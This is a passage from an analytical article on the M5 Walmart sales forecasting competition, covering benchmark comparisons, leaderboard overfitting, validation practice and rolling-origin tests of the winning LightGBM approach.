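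Measured skill depends heavily on the benchmark. The same forecasts by Im have a skill of 39% relative to the seasonal naive method, 46% relative to Croston's method and 70% relative to the naive method. A software vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, so a buyer needs to know which benchmark was used for a claimed improvement.

Applying the formula at each level gives the following results.

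| Level | ES_bu | Im | Im's skill relative to ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53.3% |
| 2 State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 39.7% |
| 3 Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31.0% |
| 4 Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42.1% |
| 5 Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34.5% |
| 6 Category in each state | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32.4% |
| 7 Department in each state | 0.654 | 0.474 | 27.5% |
| 8 Category in each store | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25.3% |
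| 9 Department in each store | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21.3% |
| 10 Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 4.5% |
| 11 Product in each state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4.1% |
| 12 Product in each store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3.4% |

Im's error was less than half of ES_bu's on total sales (level 1) but only 3.4% lower for single products in single stores (level 12). Levels 1 to 9, which carried three quarters of the weight, accounted for about 94% of Im's gain over ES_bu. The rest of the top 50 beat ES_bu by an average of 40% at level 1 but only about 3% at levels 10 to 12, where some did worse than ES_bu.

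Part of Im's skill comes from having more information. ES_bu used only past sales, whereas Im's models also used prices, events and SNAP days. Comparing ES_td with ESX suggests how much such information helps. ESX adds only the number of states that accept SNAP payments on a given day and whether the day has a special event, and this cut the error on total sales by 25.5%. Im's error on the total was still 43% lower than that of ESX, so simple information of this kind explains only part of the gap. Makridakis and colleagues think the rest probably comes from training across series and from trees' ability to capture non-linear effects, but they did not test these explanations separately.

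### Why so few teams beat ES_bu

Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, finished with a better score than ES_bu. More than half did worse than the naive method. The second column of figures counts teams by their best submission, which they could have identified only with hindsight.

| Benchmark | Teams whose final entry beat it | Teams whose best submission beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2,666 (48.4%) | 3,510 (63.7%) |
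| Seasonal naive | 1,972 (35.8%) | 2,685 (48.8%) |
| ES_bu | 415 (7.5%) | 672 (12.2%) |

Kolassa thinks the 7.5% figure is under-appreciated. He suggests, partly to provoke, using it as a rough prior probability that a forecaster will beat bottom-up exponential smoothing. He advises any company tempted to spend heavily on data scientists to first compare their forecasts with those of a simple method that costs a fraction as much.

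The 7.5% success rate is too low an estimate of what a serious team can achieve because it includes the 2,939 teams, over half the field, that stopped after the first phase. The other 2,568 teams submitted in June. If all 415 successful teams were among them, 16% of this group beat ES_bu. If all 415 were among the 1,434 teams that submitted in both phases, 29% of that group did. Both percentages are upper limits, since some successful teams may have stopped after the first phase.

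Kolassa anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that many participants may have lost interest after a first attempt, but replies that this would show that connecting standard machine learning tools is not enough to beat ES_bu. The upper limits support him, because even on the most favourable assumption, seven in ten of the teams that submitted in both phases failed to beat ES_bu.

ES_bu was also a strong benchmark. It became the main standard of comparison because it had the best score of the 24 benchmarks, half of which scored 0.956 or worse. If a retailer had chosen Croston's method in advance, its forecasts would have been much easier to beat. But every version of exponential smoothing that could capture a weekly pattern scored between 0.671 and 0.720, so a retailer would not have needed luck to choose a good one.

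Besides finding that Im beat ES_bu on 58.5% of series, Kolassa reports that ES_bu beat all five winning entries on 19.3%. This is a high share for a simple method, since six equally good methods with unrelated errors would each come first on about 17% of series. However, the winners' forecasts probably resembled one another, which makes it easier for a different kind of forecast to come first. Anderer's whole-number forecasts also lost to ES_bu on most series, so ES_bu in effect had only four competitors.

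These counts are consistent with Im's overall skill of 22.4%, because they depend almost entirely on the three product levels, where Im's skill was below 5%. Exponential smoothing was much harder to beat for individual products than for totals. Kolassa suspects that Walmart's limited use of promotions also helped ES_bu, because steady prices make future sales easier to predict from past ones.

### Whether machine learning has overtaken simple methods

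The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, drew a stronger conclusion from the same results. They call M5 the first M competition in which all the top methods were purely machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark. They note that the winners of M3 and M4 had improved on their benchmarks by less than 10%. They think retailers could gain substantially from the new methods and that forecasting experience may come to matter less.

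The claim is well founded for the official score. Of the 415 teams that beat ES_bu, 249 beat it by more than 5%, 106 by more than 10% and 42 by more than 15%. So many large margins are unlikely to be the result of one team's lucky choices, although they all come from the same four weeks. The comparison with M3 and M4 is weaker, because those contests used different data, error measures and benchmarks, and did not give three quarters of the weight to totals.

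The claim does not hold equally at every level. In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (2022), the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos later concluded that simple statistical methods fitted to one series at a time may still be competitive for very detailed data.

Other forecasters disagreed about how general the result was. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) suggest that the result might not be repeated, since every M competition has had a different winning method. Of the 73 experts they invited to take a survey, 17 responded. Asked why machine learning had done better than statistical methods for the first time, respondents most often mentioned the dataset, but they generally did not regard machine learning's success as a one-off. The survey was small and recorded opinions rather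 than forecast errors.

A direct comparison supports simple methods for single products. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) compared a close copy of Im's method with exponential smoothing on 28,298 product-store series with more than two years of data. They tested both on 13 successive four-week periods and weighted every series equally. The average RMSSE was 0.717 for the copy's LightGBM models and 0.713 for exponential smoothing. A version of exponential smoothing that chose among four forms instead of six scored 0.714.

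The difference of 0.004 is too small to show that exponential smoothing is better in general. The copy also left out Im's recursive models, and its listed features did not include prices, so the original might have done slightly better. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the contrast with the M5 result to their weighting all series equally and using 13 periods instead of one. Still, a retailer that only needs forecasts for individual products has little reason, based on this experiment, to prefer the more complex method.

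The simpler method, reduced exponential smoothing, was also somewhat cheaper. It took 0.416 seconds per series, compared with 0.710 seconds for the LightGBM models. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that computing a billion product-store forecasts would cost $5,800 with the simpler method and $9,850 with LightGBM. If Walmart made these forecasts every week, the simpler method would save it about $210,600 a year. For a company of that size, even a small difference in the cost of unsold stock or empty shelves could outweigh this saving.

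## Choosing a forecast from public leaderboard feedback

Each M5 team could enter only one set of forecasts in the final ranking, and many teams had dozens to choose from. While the public leaderboard was live, teams made about 69,000 submissions, an average of 16 for each team active in that phase. Teams saw a public score for every submission, but a good score was weak evidence that a forecast would do well in the next four weeks.

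### How far the leading methods moved

Ma and Fildes call the ranks on the two leaderboards "so different", but neither they nor Makridakis and colleagues report a rank correlation. A few leading methods have scores for both periods. Ma and Fildes report scores for Im's method, whose published code they re-ran, and for Miyahara's. Nasios and Vogklis's *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) gives the scores of their own team, Nodalpoints, which combined LightGBM models with neural networks.

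| Team | Final place | Score on the public test period | Score on the private test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| YeonJun Im | 1 | 0.634 | 0.518 |
| Masanori Miyahara | 4 | 0.613 | 0.535 |
| Nodalpoints | 21 | 0.531 | 0.552 |

The order of the three teams reverses between the public and private periods. Nodalpoints was 0.103 ahead of Im in the public period and 0.034 behind in the private one. Miyahara's method had also done poorly in tests on earlier weeks, and Ma and Fildes report that Miyahara was greatly surprised to finish fourth.

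The organisers list Nodalpoints' final score as 0.557, not 0.552. The 0.531 comes from the team's own validation, which it also used to tune its models, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy. The paper gives the training data for this test as days 1 to 1,940, which would include almost all of the test period, but this is probably a misprint. The team's LightGBM models for single stores scored 0.474 on the test period, and Ma and Fildes got the same score with Im's recursive models for single stores.

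Those recursive models were one of the six groups whose forecasts Im averaged. They had the best score of the six on the public period and the worst on the private one, at 0.667, so a team choosing among the six by public score would have picked the group with the worst private score. Across the six groups, the rank correlation between the two periods is −0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Six related groups of models are too few to estimate the correlation for the whole field.

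A correlation for the whole field would be hard to calculate properly because the actual sales were made public on 1 June, and from then on anyone could submit them to the public leaderboard as a "forecast" and get a perfect score of zero. Only the ranking from 31 May gives any indication of skill. That ranking leaves out the 1,134 teams that joined in June, and many of the other teams changed their models before the final deadline.

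### Chance, adaptive overfitting and real change

A forecasting method can score differently in two periods for three reasons: luck, selection by the public score, and a real change in how hard its task is. Let *S* be the score it actually gets in a period. Let *E* be its expected score, the average it would get if those four weeks could happen many times with the same prices, events and underlying demand but different random purchases. The gap between the two scores is then

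$$S_{\text{private}}-S_{\text{public}}=(E_{\text{private}}-E_{\text{public}})+(E_{\text{public}}-S_{\text{public}})+(S_{\text{private}}-E_{\text{private}})$$

The first bracket is the real change between the two periods. Sales may grow faster or slower, or a holiday may fall in only one period. The last bracket is luck in the private period, which averages to zero.

The middle bracket is also pure luck if the team never looked at its public score. If the team used that score to choose the forecast, the bracket is positive on average, because forecasts with lucky scores are more likely to be chosen. Adaptive overfitting is the apparent improvement that comes from repeatedly choosing models by their score on the same test data.

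Suppose a team submits 20 equally good forecasts, each with an expected score of 0.560. Each public score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.523 on average, so it looks 0.037 better than it is. Its expected score in the next period is still 0.560. This gap grows with the number of attempts, but more and more slowly.

| Equally good forecasts submitted | Average amount by which the best one looks better than it is |
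|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.050 |
| 450 (the most a team could submit in the first phase) | 0.060 |

In the final M5 ranking, 0.037 separated first place from 20th.

These figures assume that the forecasts' luck is independent. A team's submissions are usually variants of one model, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If their luck has a correlation of 0.9, the best-scoring of 20 submissions looks only about 0.012 better than it is.

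A real team also learns something from its scores, because some of its forecasts are better than others. Suppose the expected scores of the 20 forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the luck, and luck is again independent. The forecast with the best public score will then look about 0.053 better than the average forecast. It will really be about 0.026 better, so the team gains by choosing it, but only half as much as it appears to.

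Standard statistical theory can be used to estimate how far a test score is likely to be from a model's true performance when the set of models is fixed in advance. On a leaderboard, each new model may depend on the scores of the previous ones. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper by Blum and Hardt on more reliable leaderboards, explains that much of the theory then no longer applies. The organiser also does not know in advance which models people will submit, or how many. A second, hidden test set protects the final ranking, but the public scores stay inflated.

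Adaptive overfitting can't explain the largest movements in M5, because it makes private scores worse than public ones, whereas Im's score improved by 0.116 and Miyahara's by 0.078. In tests by Ma and Fildes, Im's direct models for single stores improved by 0.248, while the recursive ones got worse by 0.193. The random purchases of individual customers largely cancel out in the sales of whole stores and states, which dominate the M5 score, so a real change in sales is the more likely cause of such large shifts, although two periods are not enough to prove it.

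### How multipliers spread

Participants noticed that they could improve their public scores by multiplying all their forecasts by a constant slightly above 1, which they called a magic number. A team can tune this multiplier in a few submissions without building a new model, by trying 1.01, 1.02 and so on until the score stops improving.

Such a trick could spread easily, because participants published about 650 notebooks of code on Kaggle and started about 600 discussions. M5 was the first Kaggle contest for 1,563 participants, and public code gave them a quick way to catch up. Fifteen of these newcomers finished in the top 100.

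In the private period, multipliers slightly below 1 would have helped instead. A hypothetical example shows why a multiplier above 1 could do so much damage there. A model forecasts sales of 1,000 units a day for a department. Actual sales average 1,040 in the public period and 980 in the private one, with a standard deviation of 30 in both. The typical error, measured as the root mean squared error, combines this variation with the error in the overall level.

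| Forecast | Typical error, public period | Typical error, private period |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled: 1,000 a day | √(40² + 30²) = 50 | √(20² + 30²) = 36 |
| Multiplied by 1.04: 1,040 a day | √(0² + 30²) = 30 | √(60² + 30²) = 67 |

The multiplier cuts the public error by 40% but raises the private error by 86%. The team is right that sales were 4% above its forecast in the public period, but wrong to assume that the gap will persist. Tuning a multiplier on the leaderboard is a form of adaptive overfitting, though most of the increase in private error in this example comes from a real change in sales.

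Nasios and Vogklis found after the contest that multiplying their forecasts by 0.97 would have moved them from 21st place to first, ahead of Im. Anderer's loss multipliers show a similar reversal.

Nasios and Vogklis found a multiplier that would have put them in first place, but they chose it using the actual sales and left every other team's forecasts unchanged, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. They think validating on more periods might have made a multiplier unnecessary, but they did not test this.

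### Better entries that teams did not use

Of the 672 teams that made at least one submission that beat the ES_bu benchmark on the private period, only 415 had such a submission as their final entry. The other 257 (38%) entered a forecast that did not beat it.

This happened less often with easier benchmarks. Of the teams with a submission that beat the seasonal naive method, 27% chose one that did not. For the naive method, the share was 24%. This makes sense because a team whose forecasts are all far better than a benchmark can choose badly and still beat it.

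Makridakis and colleagues conclude that many teams failed to choose their best method, probably because of misleading validation scores. But some of the 257 teams probably had no better method to choose. A team that submits 50 variants of a mediocre forecast may beat ES_bu with one of them by luck, and it could not have identified that variant from anything known in June. The count therefore overstates what better selection could have achieved.

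Kaggle's default rule may have added to the losses. If a team selected no final entry, Kaggle used its submission with the best public score, the choice most exposed to adaptive overfitting. As the organisers describe the rule, Kaggle would also have ignored any improved forecast that the team submitted in June. The organisers do not report how many final entries Kaggle chose this way.

### How the winner chose

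YeonJun Im tested candidate models on the last four 28-day periods of the available data. For an entry prepared in June, these ran from 1 February to 22 May 2016, so the public test period was one of the four. If luck is independent from one period to the next, averaging four scores halves the effect of luck. In the example with 20 equally good forecasts, the one with the best average score would then look only 0.019 better than it is.

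Im also calculated the standard deviation of each model's errors over the four periods. The recursive models had lower errors on average than the direct models, but their errors varied more. Im kept both kinds and averaged their forecasts, whereas a team that looked only at the average error would have dropped the direct models. In the re-run by Ma and Fildes, the three recursive groups scored between 0.548 and 0.667 on the private period, while the average of all six groups' forecasts scored 0.518.

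The spread of errors matters to a retailer because it has to use the forecast for whichever four weeks come next. One model might score 0.50 in two periods and 0.70 in two others, averaging 0.60, while another scores between 0.60 and 0.62 in all four. The first is slightly better on average, but a planner who wants to avoid very bad months might reasonably choose the second. With only four periods, though, an estimate of the spread is very uncertain.

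Other high finishers also tested on several periods:

- Anderer used the last four 28-day periods.
- Jeon and Seong used the last 14.
- Miyahara used the last five.
- Nodalpoints used the public test period, the four weeks before it, and the four weeks exactly one year before the private test period.

Lahoud, in fifth place, validated on a random sample of 500 days, which is normally a poor imitation of real forecasting.

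Makridakis and colleagues count effective validation among the main lessons of M5. Testing on several periods is sound practice, but the M5 results are weak evidence that it improves a team's rank. The organisers say that the vast majority of the top 50 teams tested on at least four periods, but they had descriptions of only 17 methods. They know even less about lower-ranked teams, many of which may have validated just as carefully. Miyahara's tests on five periods had not indicated that the method would finish fourth.

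Nasios and Vogklis present their validation as a success because its average score of 0.549 was only 0.003 from their final score. But the three scores in that average were far apart (0.531, 0.519 and 0.598), so much of the closeness is due to luck. The difference rises to 0.008 with the organisers' figure of 0.557 for the final score.

### Why prizes reward variable forecasts

Kolassa argues that contests like M5 encourage participants to submit more variable forecasts. A team gains little by finishing 20th instead of 50th, but a great deal by reaching the top ten. A forecast that is sometimes excellent and sometimes bad therefore has an advantage over one that is reliably good.

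Suppose a prize requires a score below 0.54, roughly the fifth-place score in M5. A steady method has an expected score of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and a variable method has one of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If scores are normally distributed, the steady method wins a prize about 2% of the time and the variable one about 9%. The variable method also scores worse than 0.60 a quarter of the time, which the steady one almost never does. A contestant who cares only about prizes should therefore prefer the variable method, even though a retailer should prefer the steady one.

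Kolassa credits the idea to Ma and Fildes and suggests calling it "overfitting to the leaderboard". It differs from adaptive overfitting because the incentive would exist even if teams never saw a public score. Kolassa thinks participants respond to the incentive unconsciously. He also doubts that it explains the success of gradient-boosted trees, because they have done well in so many contests.

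No one has measured how strongly this incentive affected M5. Im deliberately made the winning forecast steadier, so a team could win without gambling. But among 5,507 teams, some with very variable forecasts were bound to be lucky, and a single final period is not enough to tell them from teams with better methods.

### Evidence from other Kaggle contests

Adaptive overfitting seems to be rare in Kaggle classification contests, in which a program assigns cases to categories rather than forecasting sales. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Heavy overfitting would have kept improving public scores while private scores stood still, but in most contests the two improved together.

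Roelofs and colleagues looked more closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest contests, public and private accuracy differed by about one percentage point at most. Given each submission's mistakes, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test cases would produce a gap at least as large. Large gaps were more common than luck alone predicted, especially among the top submissions, and least common among teams' first attempts. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the gaps were too small to matter much.

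Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the test cases at random. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. They conclude that differences between the test data and the data a model is later used on may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

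M5 resembles the five exceptions more than the typical contest. Its organisers split the data by date, so the public and private periods could differ in ways that a random split would have prevented. Its test set also contains less independent information than its size suggests. The public period contained 853,720 daily sales figures for products in stores, but three quarters of the score depended on 154 series of totals, all covering the same 28 days. A warm weekend or a good month for Walmart could affect nearly all of these series at once, much as the habits of seven people affected 4,000 recordings.

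The low rate of overfitting in classification contests therefore doesn't show that M5 teams avoided it. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether overfitting is more common in contests where teams predict quantities, as they did in M5. They also chose not to study changes in rank, because many teams with nearly equal scores can change places through luck alone. The same is true of M5, where 0.019 separated 20th place from 50th. This concern doesn't apply to the reversal between Im and Nodalpoints, because their scores were far apart on the public period.

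*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of Kaggle contests, also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel over the course of a contest, though both can vary considerably. This pattern describes the average contest, and the study identifies several with large gaps between the two scores.

Feedback can still improve forecasts, as Athanasopoulos and Hyndman found in their own contest. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) cite this result in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, their review of six earlier Kaggle contests, four of them on retail sales.

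M5 does not show whether feedback helps. The organisers do not report separate accuracy results for the 1,434 teams that submitted in both phases and the 1,134 that joined after the live scores had ended. Comparing the two groups would also be unfair, since teams that worked on the problem for four months were probably more committed than those that joined in the last month. Kolassa points out that only a deeper analysis could show whether teams' later submissions were more accurate on the private period than their first ones.

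## Testing the winning approach on other periods

The M5 prizes depended on four weeks of sales. Ma and Fildes tested variants of the winning approach on five successive 28-day periods, ending with the public and private test periods, to see whether it would have done as well in other weeks. Accuracy barely changed from period to period for single products in single stores, but for total sales it changed so much that the best of five models in the public period was the worst in the private one.

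### How rolling-origin evaluation works

Ma and Fildes used rolling-origin evaluation, in which they moved the origin, the last day whose sales a model may use, forward by 28 days for each new test. The average of the scores from the five tests is usually a better guide to a model's accuracy than a single score, and their spread shows how misleading a single score can be.

Hewamalage and colleagues call this the procedure of choice when there is enough data, but warn that information about the future can leak into it. For example, if a forecaster smooths or rescales a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods, sales from after the origin affect the training data. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends test periods as long as the forecasts needed in practice, and enough of them to make the average representative. The training data can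 grow with each round or keep a fixed length, whichever is closer to how the company will use the model.

Repeated testing takes computing time because each new origin normally requires a newly trained model, but a retailer may be able to retrain less often. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested global models over a full year on 28,298 of the M5 product-store series and found that retraining them less often did not harm their accuracy. The study covered only single products in single stores, so the result may not hold for totals across products or stores.

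### Five models on five periods

Ma and Fildes compared three LightGBM models with two simpler benchmarks:

- The **recursive model** is a single LightGBM model trained on all 30,490 product-store series. It forecasts recursively, with recent sales among its features.
- The **direct model** is the same except that it forecasts directly, without the recent sales.
- The **middle-out model** is a direct LightGBM model trained on the 70 series at level 9, one for each department in each store. Adding up its forecasts gives the upper levels. To get product forecasts, Ma and Fildes divided each department's forecast according to the products' shares of its sales in the previous four weeks.
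- The **bottom-up Lasso** uses a separate regression for each product-store series. Lasso is a form of linear regression that drops features of little use. The features here were price, weekday, month and events.
- The **reconciled Lasso** uses a separate regression for each of the 42,840 series at all levels, then adjusts the forecasts until they add up.

The features of the recursive and direct models came from YeonJun Im's winning entry. The table gives each model's score over all 12 levels.

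| Period in 2016 | Days | Recursive | Direct | Middle-out | Bottom-up Lasso | Reconciled Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 February | 1,830 to 1,857 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.852 | 1.032 |
| 29 February to 27 March | 1,858 to 1,885 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.706 | 0.779 |
| 28 March to 24 April | 1,886 to 1,913 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.592 | 0.594 |
| 25 April to 22 May (public) | 1,914 to 1,941 | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.777 |
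| 23 May to 19 June (private) | 1,942 to 1,969 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.669 | 0.881 |
| Average | | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.696 | 0.813 |

Ma and Fildes give 1 January as the start of the first period, but their day numbers correspond to a start on 1 February. Some of their ranks are also wrong. In the third period, for instance, they rank the recursive model third, although its score was the worst of the five.

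The recursive model scored better than the direct model in the public period (0.477 against 0.652) but worse in the private period (0.660 against 0.510). In the final M5 ranking, the direct model would have beaten Im's winning score of 0.520, while the recursive model would have finished somewhere between 250th and 416th, less than 2% ahead of the ES_bu benchmark. Yet both models used the same algorithm, the same training series and largely the same features, and their average scores over the five periods were almost equal. A team choosing between them by public score would have picked the recursive model and missed out on a prize.

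The scores for the highest and lowest levels show where the changes came from.

| Period | Total: recursive | Total: direct | Total: middle-out | Product in store: recursive | Product in store: direct | Product in store: middle-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| March | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| April | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
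| Public | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| Private | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

On total sales, the direct model's worst score was three times its best, and the recursive model's range was nearly as wide. At level 12, which covers individual products in individual stores, neither model's scores varied by more than about 7%. The recursive model was the most accurate of the five models at this level in every period, and both bottom-up LightGBM models always beat both Lasso benchmarks. Ma and Fildes conclude that the advantage of global models at this level is very robust.

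That conclusion depends on the benchmark. On average, the recursive model's error at level 12 was 10% lower than the bottom-up Lasso's. But in the private period, the Lasso had a higher error at this level than exponential smoothing (ES_bu), 0.953 compared with 0.915. Ma and Fildes did not run ES_bu on the other four periods. Petropoulos and colleagues compared exponential smoothing with LightGBM over 13 periods and found almost no difference between them for single products.

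The middle-out model also did surprisingly well at level 12. It gives every product in a department the same pattern of high and low days and ignores each product's own price, yet its average error was only about 3% above the recursive model's.

### Why the totals changed so much

In the private period the recursive and direct models were about equally accurate on single products, but the recursive model's squared error on total sales was eight times as large. This is possible because the error on a total also depends on how far the products' errors move together, which standard training ignores. If the errors on *N* series average zero, all have the same variance *σ*² and have an average correlation of *ρ*, the expected squared error of their total is

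$$N\sigma^2\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

With 30,490 series, even a tiny correlation makes a great difference. The table assumes a typical error of one unit on each series.

| Average correlation between errors | Variance of the total's error, compared with no correlation | Typical error on the total, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 175 |
| 0.0001 | 4 times | 351 |
| 0.001 | 31 times | 980 |
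| 0.01 | 306 times | 3,054 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be practically invisible in the sales of any two products. A small bias shared by all the forecasts is also hard to see in individual products. If a model's forecasts are all 0.03 units a day too low, each product's squared error rises by less than 0.1%, but the forecast of total sales is about 900 units too low every day.

Ma and Fildes measured these correlations at each level. In the public period, the recursive model's errors had the lowest average correlation of the three LightGBM models, but in the private period they had the highest at many levels. Over all five periods together, the middle-out model's errors were the least correlated. Ma and Fildes suggest that the correlations change because of events, such as extreme weather, that affect whole stores or regions at once and are missing from the data.

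The measurements fit the formula, but they don't explain why a particular model went wrong in a particular month. If two models have similar errors on single products but one has a much larger error on the total, its errors must be more correlated. Ma and Fildes did not test the suggestion about weather, and the recursive and direct models faced the same weather. One plausible difference is that a recursive model can drift, because its early errors feed into its later forecasts.

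A later experiment gives this idea some support. In *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023), Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues trained a recursive LightGBM model on the M5 products with a loss that also counted errors on the totals. Over all series, this cut the root mean squared error by 13%, from 22.39 to 19.54. The error fell by about 20% on days 15 to 28, but by only 1 or 2% on the first 14 days. When they grouped the products at random during training, the error rose by 5%, so the benefit came from using the real departments, stores and states. They averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds, which shows how much the training varies but not how much the results depend on the test period.

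The middle-out model deals with the same problem by starting from series that are already sums, so its training penalises any error shared by the products of one department in one store. Errors can still move together across departments and stores, but there are only 2,415 pairs of series, compared with about 465 million.

Training a tree model on single products and then using it to forecast a department's sales directly would not have worked. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, tried this with the grand total. A decision tree predicts averages of values from its training data, so it cannot forecast a number much larger than any of them. On monthly M5 data, their model's forecast was too low by a factor of up to 496. This failure is separate from the one Ma and Fildes found, because adding up product forecasts avoids it. The middle-out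 model also avoids it, since Ma and Fildes trained it on department sales.

### The winning entry over the same five periods

Im's entry averaged six groups of models, half of them recursive and half direct. Ma and Fildes ran the published code on all five periods. They also quote scores for the same periods from Masanori Miyahara, who finished fourth with direct models.

| Period | Im (1st) | Miyahara (4th) | Middle-out |
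|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.534 |
| March | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.631 |
| April | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| Public | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.576 |
| Private | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.567 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.589 | 0.563 |

Miyahara was understandably surprised to finish fourth, since the method's scores before the final, private period averaged 0.602 and only April's was good. The winner, Im, had little more reason for confidence, with an average of 0.600. Miyahara's method and Ma and Fildes's direct model both did well in April and the final period and badly in the other three. The two models were built separately, so the swings in their scores probably reflect real differences between the periods more than chance variation in training.

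Averaging made Im's forecasts steadier. In April and the private period, the average of the six groups beat every group. In the other three periods, it scored between the best group and the worst. In the public period, the six groups scored from 0.474 to 0.852 and the average scored 0.634, a reasonable compromise for someone who didn't know which group would do best.

The middle-out model beat Im's entry in four of the five periods, but two of these wins were by only 0.001 and 0.009. It was not clearly steadier either, because its scores had a lower standard deviation (0.046 against 0.060) but a wider range (0.122 against 0.116).

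Im had already checked the models on the 16 weeks that make up the four earlier periods. That should have favoured Im's entry, which makes the middle-out model's better scores there more impressive. In the private period, the only one Im could not have used, Im's entry was ahead by 0.049.

The same results show how rolling-origin evaluation could have helped a team. Among Im's six groups, the recursive models for single departments within stores had the best average over the four earlier periods. Their private score was 0.548, good enough for about 11th place, while the group with the best public score had the worst private score of the six. But the average was far from a perfect guide, since it ranked all three recursive groups ahead of all three direct ones, and a direct group had the best private score, 0.525.

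Ma and Fildes also tested whether training separate models for smaller groups of products, as Im did, helps. At level 12, models trained on more products were slightly more accurate on average. For the overall score, the effect depended on the type of model. The recursive models improved as the groups became smaller, from an average of 0.618 for whole stores to 0.577 for departments within stores, while the direct models got worse, from 0.664 to 0.735.

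### Correcting product forecasts with a forecast of the total

If adding up product forecasts gives unreliable totals, a forecaster could predict the totals separately and correct the product forecasts to match. Matthias Anderer, the runner-up, did this with the neural network N-BEATS. Makridakis and colleagues considered such corrections beneficial, but Ma and Fildes point out that the corrections can help only if the separate forecast is more accurate than the sum of the product forecasts.

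They therefore tested N-BEATS on the top five levels. For total sales, it scored 0.585 in the public period and 0.344 in the private one. The direct model scored 0.565 and 0.188, and the middle-out model 0.368 and 0.277. N-BEATS was less accurate than both at all five levels in both periods, and it beat the recursive model only in the private period. By this test, a team with a good direct model would have made its forecasts worse by moving them towards those of N-BEATS.

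However, the test does not show whether the correction helped Anderer. Anderer's final entry scored 0.186 on total sales, far better than the N-BEATS forecast meant to guide it. This is possible because Anderer used N-BEATS mainly to set the overall level for the four weeks and left the daily pattern to LightGBM. A forecast can have the right four-week average and still be wrong on most days, and Ma and Fildes measured only the daily errors.

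Anderer's analysis after the contest shows how much accuracy depended on the overall level of the forecasts. According to *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, the best constant for the public period would have given a score of 0.529, almost the same as the second-place score of 0.528. So the method could have been equally accurate in both periods, but for the public period this required a constant that Anderer found from the actual sales.

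Ma and Fildes did not run the scaling step that Alan Lahoud used to finish fifth. They say only that the summed forecasts were too erratic to provide consistent evidence for it.

### Combining the best forecasts for each level

Optimal reconciliation is a more systematic way to combine forecasts from different levels. The forecaster first forecasts each level separately. These forecasts usually don't add up across levels, so the forecaster then looks for the closest set that does. In the simplest version, the closest set is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

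Suppose the forecasts for two products are 6 and 4 units, but a separate forecast for their total is 13. The closest consistent set is 7, 5 and 12, which changes each forecast by one unit. With thousands of products, nearly all of the adjustment falls on the product forecasts and the total hardly changes. If the sum of 30,490 product forecasts is 1,000 units below the forecast of the total, raising each product forecast by about 0.03 units closes the gap.

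Ma and Fildes used the middle-out forecasts for levels 1 to 9 and bottom-up forecasts for the three product levels, then reconciled them. The scores at the upper levels stayed the same. When the product forecasts came from the recursive model, the average score at level 12 was 0.835, close to the recursive model's own 0.833 and better than the middle-out model's 0.855. The overall average improved from 0.563 to 0.556. When the product forecasts came from the direct model, the overall average stayed at 0.563.

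The gain in the M5 score is small because the three product levels make up only a quarter of the score. The result may matter more to a retailer, who can get nearly the best product forecasts and the steadier totals in one consistent set. However, reconciliation does not fix poor forecasts. The reconciled Lasso did worse than the bottom-up Lasso in every period, and its level 9 error in the private period was almost twice as large.

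### Whether the result was "somewhat of a lottery"

Ma and Fildes conclude that the leading approach performed so inconsistently that the final M5 rankings are "somewhat of a lottery". For example, the middle-out model, which they recommend, had the best average score of the five models they compared, but its score of 0.567 in the private period would have put it around 34th place. The direct model would have come first, although it did worse than the middle-out model in the other four periods.

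The phrase suits the order of the leading teams better than the gap between Im's method and a simple one. Im's entry beat the bottom-up Lasso in all five periods. The size of its lead was much less certain:

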